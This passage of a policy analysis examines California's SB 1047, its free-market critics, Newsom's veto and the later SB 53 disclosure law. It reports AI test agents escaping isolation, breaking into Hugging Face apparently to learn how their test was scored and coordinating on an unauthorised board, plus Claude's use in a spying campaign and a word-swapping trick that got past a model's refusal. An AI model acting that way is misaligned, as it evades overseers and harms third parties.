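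The comparison fits the bill's third critical harm better because that harm covers an AI model acting with little human oversight. It was the least familiar of the harms in 2024.

### Start-ups, and who should regulate

Greenhut wrote that the bill would burden start-ups that lack the lawyers to deal with it. Like Reason's August articles, his column left out the bill's $100 million threshold, and a company that could spend that much on a training run could afford a lawyer. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have moved only with inflation, so a start-up that trained its own model for $5 million would have stayed outside the law.

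The coalition letter made a related objection to the $100 million test. Large cloud customers negotiate private discounts, so the signatories thought the "average market price" of computing would be nearly impossible to determine, which would leave developers subject to "regulatory whim". The pricing problem is real, but the letter doesn't mention that the bill based the test on the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the company would have made the first estimate.

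A young cloud company would have been a better example for Greenhut. If it ran a large enough computing cluster, it would have had to check its biggest customers' identities. Penalties could have reached $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. Greenhut didn't discuss these checks, which the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called "industry-killing" in a separate letter asking for a veto.

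Greenhut warned that AI companies could easily move to Austin or Seattle. California does have to worry about losing employers, but the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company was based. A company that moved to Texas and kept selling its model to Californians might still have been subject to the law. He also predicted "incalculable penalties", but the bill capped civil penalties at a percentage of training cost. It did not cap damages, so his description would have been accurate for those.

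On whether Washington should regulate AI, Greenhut quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute. In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, Rinehart (2024) said it was highly contested that advanced models would pose a threat, and that if they were dangerous "in the way that some claim", the federal government should regulate them. Greenhut omitted that phrase when he quoted the passage.

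A columnist can consistently doubt a danger and say that someone else should handle it if it is real. In practice, though, following both arguments, California would do nothing whether or not the danger existed, and Congress had passed no law of its own. Rinehart did at least point to an alternative. The federal AI Safety Institute had just agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before release, which he thought had its own problems but was "far better than SB 1047". The agreements were voluntary, so a company could decline to make one.

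### "No real-world examples"

Eight groups signed the letter, dated 27 August 2024, the day before the Assembly passed the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces it in full. The signatories included the free-market groups NetChoice and TechFreedom, but also Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as center-left in its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. So groups outside the right also claimed that the harms were theoretical, though not every opponent of the bill did. The California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" and criticized only SB 1047's approach.

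The signatories wrote that there were "no real-world examples" of anyone using a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots) to cause a mass-casualty event. That was true in August 2024, and nobody has publicly documented a case since.

A clean record is informative only if a catastrophe would probably have happened by then. ChatGPT had been public for 21 months. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mass-casualty attack with an AI model's help was 2 percent a year. The chance of getting through 21 months without one would be about 97 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would still be about 83 percent. So nobody could tell from the record whether the danger was negligible or intolerable.

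The record also came from models below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Rinehart's article gives estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra. A California State Assembly committee analysis said in June that the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Nobody could have misused a model that didn't exist, so the absence of examples is weak evidence of how dangerous it would be.

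The letter's one other piece of evidence is a quotation from a ScienceDaily report. According to the report, language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills, so they pose "no existential threat to humanity". Even if that is right, a model that can't teach itself anything can still pass on what it learned in training, and a $500 million cyberattack would be a critical harm without threatening humanity's existence.

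The signatories contrasted these theoretical harms with damage to California's innovation economy, which they called "all too real". But that damage was also a prediction, because the bill had not taken effect. The signatories could draw on experience such as Europe's record with technology rules, and the bill's supporters could point to past weapons attacks and cyberattacks, but neither was a direct test of a frontier AI law.

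The demand for examples still has some merit, because people can imagine an unlimited number of disasters and a legislature can't pass laws against all of them. But legislatures don't have to wait for a harm to occur before asking how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much a law would reduce it.

### When would a law pay for itself?

American judges have long reasoned this way about negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand set out a formula under which a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The formula applies even if no such accident has happened before.

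Rinehart used the formula to argue that SB 1047's standard of reasonable care was absurd. He quoted a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who valued the world economy at $100 trillion and supposed a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy it. The formula then seems to justify any precaution costing up to $10 trillion.

The figure is so large because it assumes that the precaution would remove the whole danger. A precaution that cut the chance from 10 percent to 9.99 percent would be worth $10 billion, a thousand times less. The commenter also admitted that a court would in practice deal with smaller harms, since no one would survive the worst case to sue.

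The same reasoning works for a whole law. A law that costs C dollars a year and is meant to prevent a harm of H dollars breaks even if it reduces the yearly probability of that harm by C/H. For example, a hypothetical law that costs $10 million a year and guards against a $500 million cyberattack would break even if it cut the yearly chance of the attack by 10/500, or two percentage points, such as from 3 percent to 1 percent.

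That is quite demanding, because if the yearly chance of the attack was only 1 percent to begin with, even a law that always prevented it would cost more than it saved. But $500 million was the least damage a cyberattack had to cause to count under the bill, and the required reduction in risk is much smaller for larger harms.

| Yearly cost of the law (invented) | Reduction needed for a $500 million harm | For a $10 billion harm | For a $100 billion harm |
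|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2 percentage points | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $100 million | 20 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| $1 billion | Impossible | 10 points | 1 point |

Counting deaths also changes the result. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that value, an attack that killed 1,000 people would cost $13 billion before counting property damage, and the $10 million law would need to reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by less than a tenth of a percentage point to break even.

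A free-market critic has two good replies. The first is that C is much larger than the fees for lawyers and auditors, because it includes the value of everything the law keeps people from inventing. That value can be large. Greenhut pointed out in his earlier column that nearly 43,000 Americans die in car crashes each year and that self-driving cars could save thousands of them. If self-driving cars could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a rule that delayed them by a year would lead to about 4,300 more deaths. If SB 1047 had held back AI research worth even $1 billion a year, preventing a $500 million attack could not have made up for the loss.

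The other reply is that the law might not reduce the probability of harm. Attackers could use a foreign model, or one too cheap for the law to cover, and the largest American companies might have run the same tests voluntarily. In either case the law would not be worth its cost, however terrible the harm.

These replies are much stronger than calling the harm theoretical, but they are also predictions and need evidence. Greenhut gave no estimate of the lost innovation and didn't argue that the bill's tests would catch nothing.

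A law can also help produce the missing evidence. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents and publish redacted audit reports. Someone who thinks the danger is unproven might find those reports useful, since they would show over time whether it was real.

### What happened after the column

New evidence has emerged on both sides since 2024. Three of the main developments concern hacking and one concerns biology, and none would have met SB 1047's definition of critical harm.

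In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on companies and government agencies. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work. This is Anthropic's own account, and the percentage is hard for outsiders to check. The closest item on the bill's list is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but Anthropic reported theft of information and no damage near the $500 million minimum.

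The campaign came a little over a year after Anthropic warned California that serious misuse might be one to three years away. The hackers did less harm than the bill was meant to prevent, but they used a commercial AI model to do most of a job that once needed a skilled team.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. RedState's *The Chilling Threat for Humanity Quietly Spreading Inside Silicon Valley's AI Labs* (2026) gives the popular version, that they broke in to steal the answer key to their test. METR investigated and reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. By METR's count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack,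 which they coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

This resembles the bill's third critical harm more closely than any earlier event. The agents acted with little human oversight, and a person who deliberately broke into a company's computers would be committing a crime. But nobody died, and no public report puts the damage near $500 million.

SB 1047 might still have required OpenAI to report the escape, which resembles two kinds of safety incident listed in the bill, autonomous behaviour and a failure of controls. If the episode demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed, the company would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the report would have been due by about 23 July.

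The bill's ban on unreasonably risky models would probably not have applied, however, because it exempted evaluations and the agents escaped during one. The shutdown requirement that Greenhut mocked as an "easy button" would have applied, but OpenAI couldn't have used it to stop the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July, because it didn't identify its own agents as the likely source until a week later.

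In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's 2025 definition of the level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A Critical rating measures what a model can do and doesn't require that anyone has been hurt, so it is different from a critical harm despite the similar name.

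Under SB 1047, the rating would have mattered in OpenAI's risk assessment before release. OpenAI could still have released Astra if its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full abilities to a small group. Although OpenAI rates its own models and benefits from a reputation for building powerful ones, the rating also led it to restrict a product it could otherwise have sold more widely.

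The best evidence for Greenhut's side is a randomised trial published in 2026. Researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the common fear that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker.

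The trial doesn't settle the matter. Only four or five people in each group finished, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks, but not by enough to rule out luck. The models dated from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners, whereas a trained biologist might need help with different things. Even so, the trial directly tested a claim that both sides had mostly argued about from intuition.

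Someone redoing the break-even calculation in October 2026 should therefore use a higher probability of a major cyberattack than in 2024 and be more careful about assuming that AI helps amateurs with biology. The letter's statement that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties remains true as far as anyone knows. Greenhut's joke about films is less apt than it was, because AI agents have escaped from a test and attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

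### How free-market writers responded in 2026

The incidents changed few minds among the writers who had opposed regulation, but they did change some of the arguments.

A column published on 13 August 2026 in Townhall, a conservative website, came closest to Greenhut's position. It doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier. The column presents the views of Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Basharzad objected to regulating AI based on effects it could have instead of those it is having, and concluded that "we should do nothing about AI."

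Basharzad was responding to an open letter called "We Must Act Now", which was largely about AI's effect on the economy. He quoted the economist John Cochrane's joke that AI was visible everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics". Basharzad's advice to wait for the data has some merit for economic harms, because job losses appear in the statistics over months and years, and governments can respond as they grow. It works less well for catastrophic harms, because the first evidence of one might be a pandemic.

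The column also says that AI's effects can't yet be measured accurately, then lists several benefits, including lower electricity prices and more entry-level jobs, without giving figures. By the time of the open letter, free-market economists were no longer all on the same side. According to Townhall, its signatories include Tyler Cowen, who had declared AI safety dead two years earlier, and Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with him.

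Ann Coulter, in The American Conservative's *The Secret's Out*, thought AI was too stupid to fear. Her examples were a robot vacuum cleaner that still got stuck under the couch and Google's AI, which kept cutting sentences when she asked it only to correct punctuation. But AI models are often much better at some tasks than at others that look easier, so a model that punctuates badly could still help an attacker find security flaws.

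Coulter's column also shows, unintentionally, how a safeguard can be bypassed. When Google's model refused to edit a passage about ethnic and religious groups, she replaced the sensitive words with harmless ones such as "Canadian" and "tariffs", and the model edited it. A determined criminal can probably use the same method.

James Czerniawski, who heads emerging technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, gave a more serious answer in The Blaze (2026). He said that AI poses real risks and that the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic deserved serious investigation. But he saw the incidents as engineering failures that companies could fix by isolating their tests, restricting access, monitoring models more closely and training them to respect boundaries. He did not think they justified slowing down the whole industry.

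He was arguing against a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development. The proposal would go much further than SB 1047, which set no general limit on how fast anyone could build. Czerniawski suspected that the proposal would protect established companies, since they can afford to comply with rules that would put a new competitor out of business.

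He cited GPT-2 as evidence that predictions of doom have a poor record, writing that it "didn't destroy civilization." He noted that OpenAI had withheld the full version in 2019, when Amodei was its research director. But by his own account, OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so the example shows at most that people can exaggerate lesser dangers.

Czerniawski's list of fixes resembles what SB 1047 would have required of developers. He also wanted policymakers to judge companies by whether they made the fixes, which would require knowing what had gone wrong and how the companies had responded. Companies may volunteer this information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, but only a legal duty would get it from a company that preferred to withhold it.

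The computer scientist Cal Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, also took the attack on Hugging Face seriously, but not as a sign of the apocalypse. He thought OpenAI had been negligent and expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His forecast is plausible, but the two can overlap, since a severe enough cyberattack on a power grid or hospital network would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047.

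Much of the argument in September was about human extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. The Daily Wire treated Coxon's warning as a pitch for government regulation. RedState, also conservative, found it "scary as all heck" and complained that the companies were building the technology anyway. RedState's writer also criticized Anthony Fauci and the Covid vaccine. Distrust of experts is common on the right, and it made this writer more worried about AI.

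*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary that also raises concerns about data centres and job losses, makes the case against the extinction forecasts well. It quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who called the forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Vermeer and his colleagues had studied whether nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate could cause human extinction. They couldn't rule it out, but found that all three required human action and that anyone attempting to cause extinction would face great obstacles.

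This is a strong reply to Hubinger's number but a much weaker one to a law like SB 1047, which, as with Chau's article, never depended on the extinction claim. Many writers in 2026 answered only that claim, which is easier to rebut.

Unlike Greenhut, Matthew Petti accepted that AI had harmful uses, but he went furthest in arguing that the proposed safety measures would make them worse. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published in Reason on 22 September 2026, he argued that the fear of superintelligence would leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He wrote that a ban on uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI and from building defences against its misuse.

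Petti attributed the warnings from inside the AI companies to an "almost religious belief" that the companies share with their critics. This explanation has the same weakness as Chau's account of the safety movement's donors. Petti also raised better questions, such as whether AI's abilities will always be uneven and whether being smarter would be enough to overcome human institutions. These questions point to real weaknesses in the extinction argument, but they matter less for the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out in a few days by agents that were uneven and no more than clever.

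His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and the government's improvised restrictions on new models in the summer of 2026 give it some support. But the worry applies much more to bans and government control of research than to safety laws in general. SB 1047, for instance, required no licence. It might have discouraged companies from releasing model weights, which would have made AI less open, but the public would also have learned more about what those companies were doing.

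## Newsom's veto of SB 1047 compared with the columnists' reasons

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. An override needed a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Senate had passed the bill with more than two-thirds, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short.

Greenhut praised the veto that week in the American Spectator. He and the governor agreed on protecting California's AI industry and regulating the uses of AI. But Newsom rejected Greenhut's main argument in his September column, that the harms were theoretical, and some of the governor's objections would lead to more regulation.

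### The veto message

Newsom (2024) began *SB 1047 Veto Message* with the economy, noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The figure shows how much the state has at stake in AI, but not how many of the 32 would ever have spent $100 million training a model.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". The bill did have this gap. Biden's executive order had partly avoided the same gap by setting a much lower threshold for biological models. SB 1047 had no such provision, and its $100 million test would have excluded nearly all of those models. Such a gap is usually a reason to extend a bill, but Newsom did not ask for a lower threshold.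 He also gave no evidence that a partial law would make people complacent.

Newsom next complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill did ignore ordinary uses, but its duties fell on the developer and concerned critical harms, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would not have had to file anything.

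These two objections are hard to satisfy with one law. A rule based on where businesses deploy AI would cover a hospital that uses a small model to read scans, but it would do little about a small model that helps a criminal design a virus, because the criminal wouldn't register that use as high-risk.

Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on evidence. He objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as a better model. Such an analysis would forecast danger based on what models can do and how fast they are improving, so it could justify a law before anyone had been hurt. SB 1047's tests and incident reports would have supplied some of the data. The federal institute proved an unreliable substitute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center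 for AI Standards and Innovation, and Ball described the office's turmoil in 2026.

The rest of the message made arguments that a supporter of the bill could have made. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in national security risks. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

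In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener summed up the veto message as a complaint that his bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while there was still time to amend the bill. He also told KQED, for *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office as the bill went through the legislature.

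### What Greenhut took from it

In *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, Greenhut quotes only the passage of Newsom's veto message about California's 32 companies. His other arguments are his own or come from allies. He says the bill would have become a national standard, created another bureaucracy and let lawmakers with little expertise dictate how companies build models. He calls the effort to prevent a catastrophe "rather far-fetched" and says regulation should focus on "demonstrable harmful effects". He then writes that the governor "seemed to recognize these points".

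| Reason | Greenhut | Newsom | Likely effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI industry is valuable | Yes | Yes | Less |
| Regulate uses, not models | Yes | Largely | Less for developers, possibly much more for businesses that use AI |
| Require evidence | Yes, of harmful effects | Yes, including trends in capabilities | Less on Greenhut's test; on Newsom's, it depends on the findings |
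| The catastrophe is far-fetched | Yes | No | Less |
| Lawmakers lack the expertise | Yes | Not mentioned | Less |
| The bill adds a bureaucracy | Yes | Mentions the new board without criticising it | Less |
| California shouldn't set the national standard | Yes | No, if Congress fails to act | Less from the states |
| Smaller models may be as dangerous | Not mentioned | Yes | More |
| Safety protocols are needed before a disaster | Not mentioned | Yes | More |

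Greenhut admits that Newsom had promised to keep looking for other forms of AI regulation and had signed some "dubious" AI bills. But his column doesn't mention that Newsom had expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Others who welcomed the veto were more candid about this. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called the remark about a California-only approach "misguided". Ball warned in Hyperdimensional that people who got their news from social media would wrongly think Newsom had given up on regulating AI. The American Enterprise Institute made a mistake closer to Greenhut's. It compared the bill's liability rules to penalising carmakers for road accidents and wrote that Newsom "ultimately agreed", but the passage it quoted is about how people deploy AI, and Newsom's message never discusses developers' liability.

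Greenhut's supporting sources are also less independent than they look. To show that the harms are theoretical, he quotes "a letter from prominent tech groups", the August letter that his employer, R Street, had signed. He disclosed that in his September column but not here. He identifies Adam Thierer as an R Street colleague, but cites an editorial by the Southern California News Group without mentioning that he sat on its editorial board. The exception is Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, who thought the real risks of AI were deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign propaganda rather than robots with red laser eyes, a contrast that leaves out a person using a model to build a weapon.

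### Should law address outputs or capabilities?

The most important idea in the column is Thierer's, and the R Street Institute published his full argument the day after the veto. He argued that regulation "should not bottle up underlying system capabilities" but should "address real-world outputs and system performance". In practice, officials would look at particular uses of AI, weigh costs and benefits, and act on provable risks. Existing agencies would do most of this work, leaving the rest to lawsuits.

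Suppose a home insurer uses an AI model to assess storm damage, and the model wrongly rejects a thousand claims. The homeowners know they haven't been paid, so they can complain or sue. A regulator can compare the rejections with the damage, order the insurer to pay and fine it. Other insurers will then check their own software. Rules for the model's developer would add little, since the same model may be used to write harmless emails elsewhere. Thierer's principle works well here because the harm is visible, the victims can be compensated and the wrongdoer can afford to pay.

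Now suppose someone uses a model to make a virus spread more easily, then releases the virus. No regulator sees the private conversation with the model, and the first real-world effect may be an outbreak, when it is too late to use the law to prevent one. Prison won't deter an attacker who expects to die, and no court can compensate the dead. The developer could be sued, but, as Ball later argued, a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its own value.

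Thierer could reply that the law should control the physical steps instead, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. This is a good answer for some biological threats, though it depends on every supplier taking part. A cyberattack has no similar step, because the attacker needs only code and a connection.

How the principle applies to SB 1047 also depends on what counts as "system performance". The bill's testing rules fit the principle quite well if performance includes how a model behaves in a test, but if it means only effects in the world, the principle rules out action before the first attack. Thierer's own examples favour the broader meaning. He cites the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as agencies that already handle AI in their fields, and both judge products before the public uses them. A drug company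 must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, which is a heavier duty than any in SB 1047. These examples support regulating one industry at a time, but not waiting for harm before acting.

The veto left California with roughly the system Thierer preferred. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary injury law. Each company would still decide privately what reasonable care meant, and a court might disagree after an accident. SB 1047 would have specified some of the steps in advance and let the state seek an injunction against a company that refused to test its models.

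Thierer's principle doesn't necessarily lead to light regulation either. A Colorado law regulates AI by its uses and requires impact assessments to prevent discrimination, and the R Street piece warned that such laws raise many of the same concerns as SB 1047. It also predicted that the federal government would probably keep the lead on frontier models, but Trump rescinded Biden's order less than four months later.

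### Who lobbied the governor

Greenhut wrote that the veto "isn't so much a political story about lobbying and special interests" as one about how a free society treats innovation. He was mocking Politico's account by Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte, which also circulated under the title *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

White and Korte name Meta and OpenAI among the companies that fought the bill, and Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway among the investors. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, names Jason Kinney, whom Andreessen's firm hired, as one of the lobbyists. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday party in breach of the state's Covid rules.

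The published lobbying and donation figures are harder to connect to the veto. Meta and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. These donations gave him reason to listen to the industry, but they don't show that he vetoed the bill in exchange for them.

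Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call (2024) quotes them as calling it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". This overstated developers' duty under the bill, especially after the amendments made days later. Lofgren, who organised the letter, also wrote to the Assembly speaker and urged other lawmakers to vote no. The American Prospect calculated that she and two other signatories, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies in groups that opposed the bill. The total includes donations from employees.

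Pelosi came out against the bill the day after the letter. White and Korte report that many people thought she was trying to weaken Wiener, who was likely to compete with Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress, but this is a guess about her motives.

Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill in an op-ed for Fortune, mainly because of its effect on open models. She had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier in the year, and on the day of the veto he named her as one of the experts who would help the state design safeguards. Fortune (2024) notes that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Another adviser, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, had also opposed the bill, according to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*. One of the bill's sponsors told Politico that it was ironic to put its opponents in charge of safeguards. Li answered that if start-up founders had a conflict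 of interest, so did the leaders of the big technology companies, who had always had the most influence.

### The polls and the Los Angeles Times

Polls on SB 1047 produced very different results depending on how they described the bill. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for government oversight of AI, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave arguments from both sides.

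Bold Decision, a polling firm, asked a very different question in a survey that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. Respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, and that small start-ups could face fines in the tens of millions for disobeying "state bureaucrats" (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The question didn't mention safety or give any argument for the bill. Wiener told The American Prospect that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

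Dean Ball then helped the AI Policy Institute write a fairer question, published with *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The question listed the bill's main duties, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

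| Dates of survey (2024) | Pollster | People surveyed | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |

The September poll is the most credible of the three because a leading critic of the bill helped to write it. Respondents still weren't told about the $100 million threshold, which might have raised support, or about possible costs to start-ups, which might have lowered it. A later question mentioned those costs and prominent people on each side, and the supporters' lead shrank to 15 points, 48 to 33 percent.

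Most voters probably had no firm opinion of the bill before a pollster described it. In July, 34 percent could not say whether Newsom should sign it, 52 percent wanted him to, and 14 percent wanted a veto. Still, the September result suggests that free-market writers had not won over the public. Even among Republicans, 53 percent supported the bill.

The Los Angeles Times editorial board backed the bill in August in *Why California should lead on AI regulation*. It answered the members of Congress who called the risks hypothetical by arguing that laws against today's misuse of AI don't remove the need to prevent future harm. It said lawmakers had waited too long on data privacy and social media and were still trying to catch up. The board would have preferred a federal law but didn't expect one soon, and hoped a California law would push the federal government to act. It reported the objection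 that liability would discourage developers from sharing their models, but did not answer it.

### Did the columns influence the veto?

Politico, the Los Angeles Times and KQED do not credit any columnist with a part in the veto, and Newsom cited none in his message. Greenhut's American Spectator column and Thierer's article came out after the decision. Reason's August articles and Greenhut's September column came out before it, but nothing on record shows that Newsom read them.

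Of the opinion articles, Li's has the clearest link to the veto. Pelosi cited it in her statement against the bill, and Newsom made Li an adviser. But he may have been responding to Li's reputation as a scientist rather than to her op-ed.

The reasons Newsom shared with the columnists could have come from many other people. Lofgren also wanted rules based on evidence, and technology companies had been warning about innovation for months. Newsom also had his own views on regulation. The Los Angeles Times reports that he was drawn to politics partly by his annoyance at a city rule requiring a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and he rejected a similar one the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Given that record, he might well have vetoed the AI bill even if no columnist had written about it.

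Newsom described his deliberations as unusually open to persuasion. At a conference in September, he listened backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, the decision depends on "who the last person on the call was". Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who couldn't judge the technical claims might have heard so many warnings from industry that a veto seemed safer. Kousser offered this as a guess, but it is plausible, and if he is right, columns could have contributed slightly to the veto by adding to the warnings.

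R Street appealed to Newsom more directly by signing a letter that asked him to veto the bill. Ball's part in the September poll shows that even supporters of the bill treated him as a serious representative of its opponents.

The free-market writers may have influenced the bill's text more than the veto. Wiener's June amendments addressed Ball's complaint about cheap models, though Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists for the change. The amendments limited SB 1047 to very expensive models, and Newsom objected to that limit when he vetoed the bill.

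## The disclosure laws of 2025: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't prohibit the release of any model.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom recruited a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust, but verify". *What They Are Saying*, a press release for SB 53 from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes their finding that the evidence of weapons risks and loss of control "has grown" since their draft in March. Li and Chayes had both opposed SB 1047, but they put their names to this finding.

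The same month, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and the rewritten version closely follows California's law.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. It replaces SB 1047's $100 million test with heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

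This revives R Street's 2024 complaint that cheaper computing would bring smaller companies under the law, but the consequences are much milder this time. A smaller developer has to publish a short report with each new model, listing details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalty clause names only large developers. The revenue test would also exempt a company from the heavier duties if it had raised billions from investors but sold very little.

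The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
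- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a person carried out using a model's precise instructions, but SB 53 does not. A hacker who used a model to black out a city would fall outside SB 53's definition as long as the hacker stayed in charge. In a case like the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, where people made only a handful of the decisions, a court would have to decide whether that much involvement counts as meaningful oversight.

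A large developer's safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The company decides what to promise in the framework, but must then comply with it. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card, the technical report that companies already publish with their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models in-house.

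Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law lists four kinds of incident. Three involve harm: a catastrophe as defined above, a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

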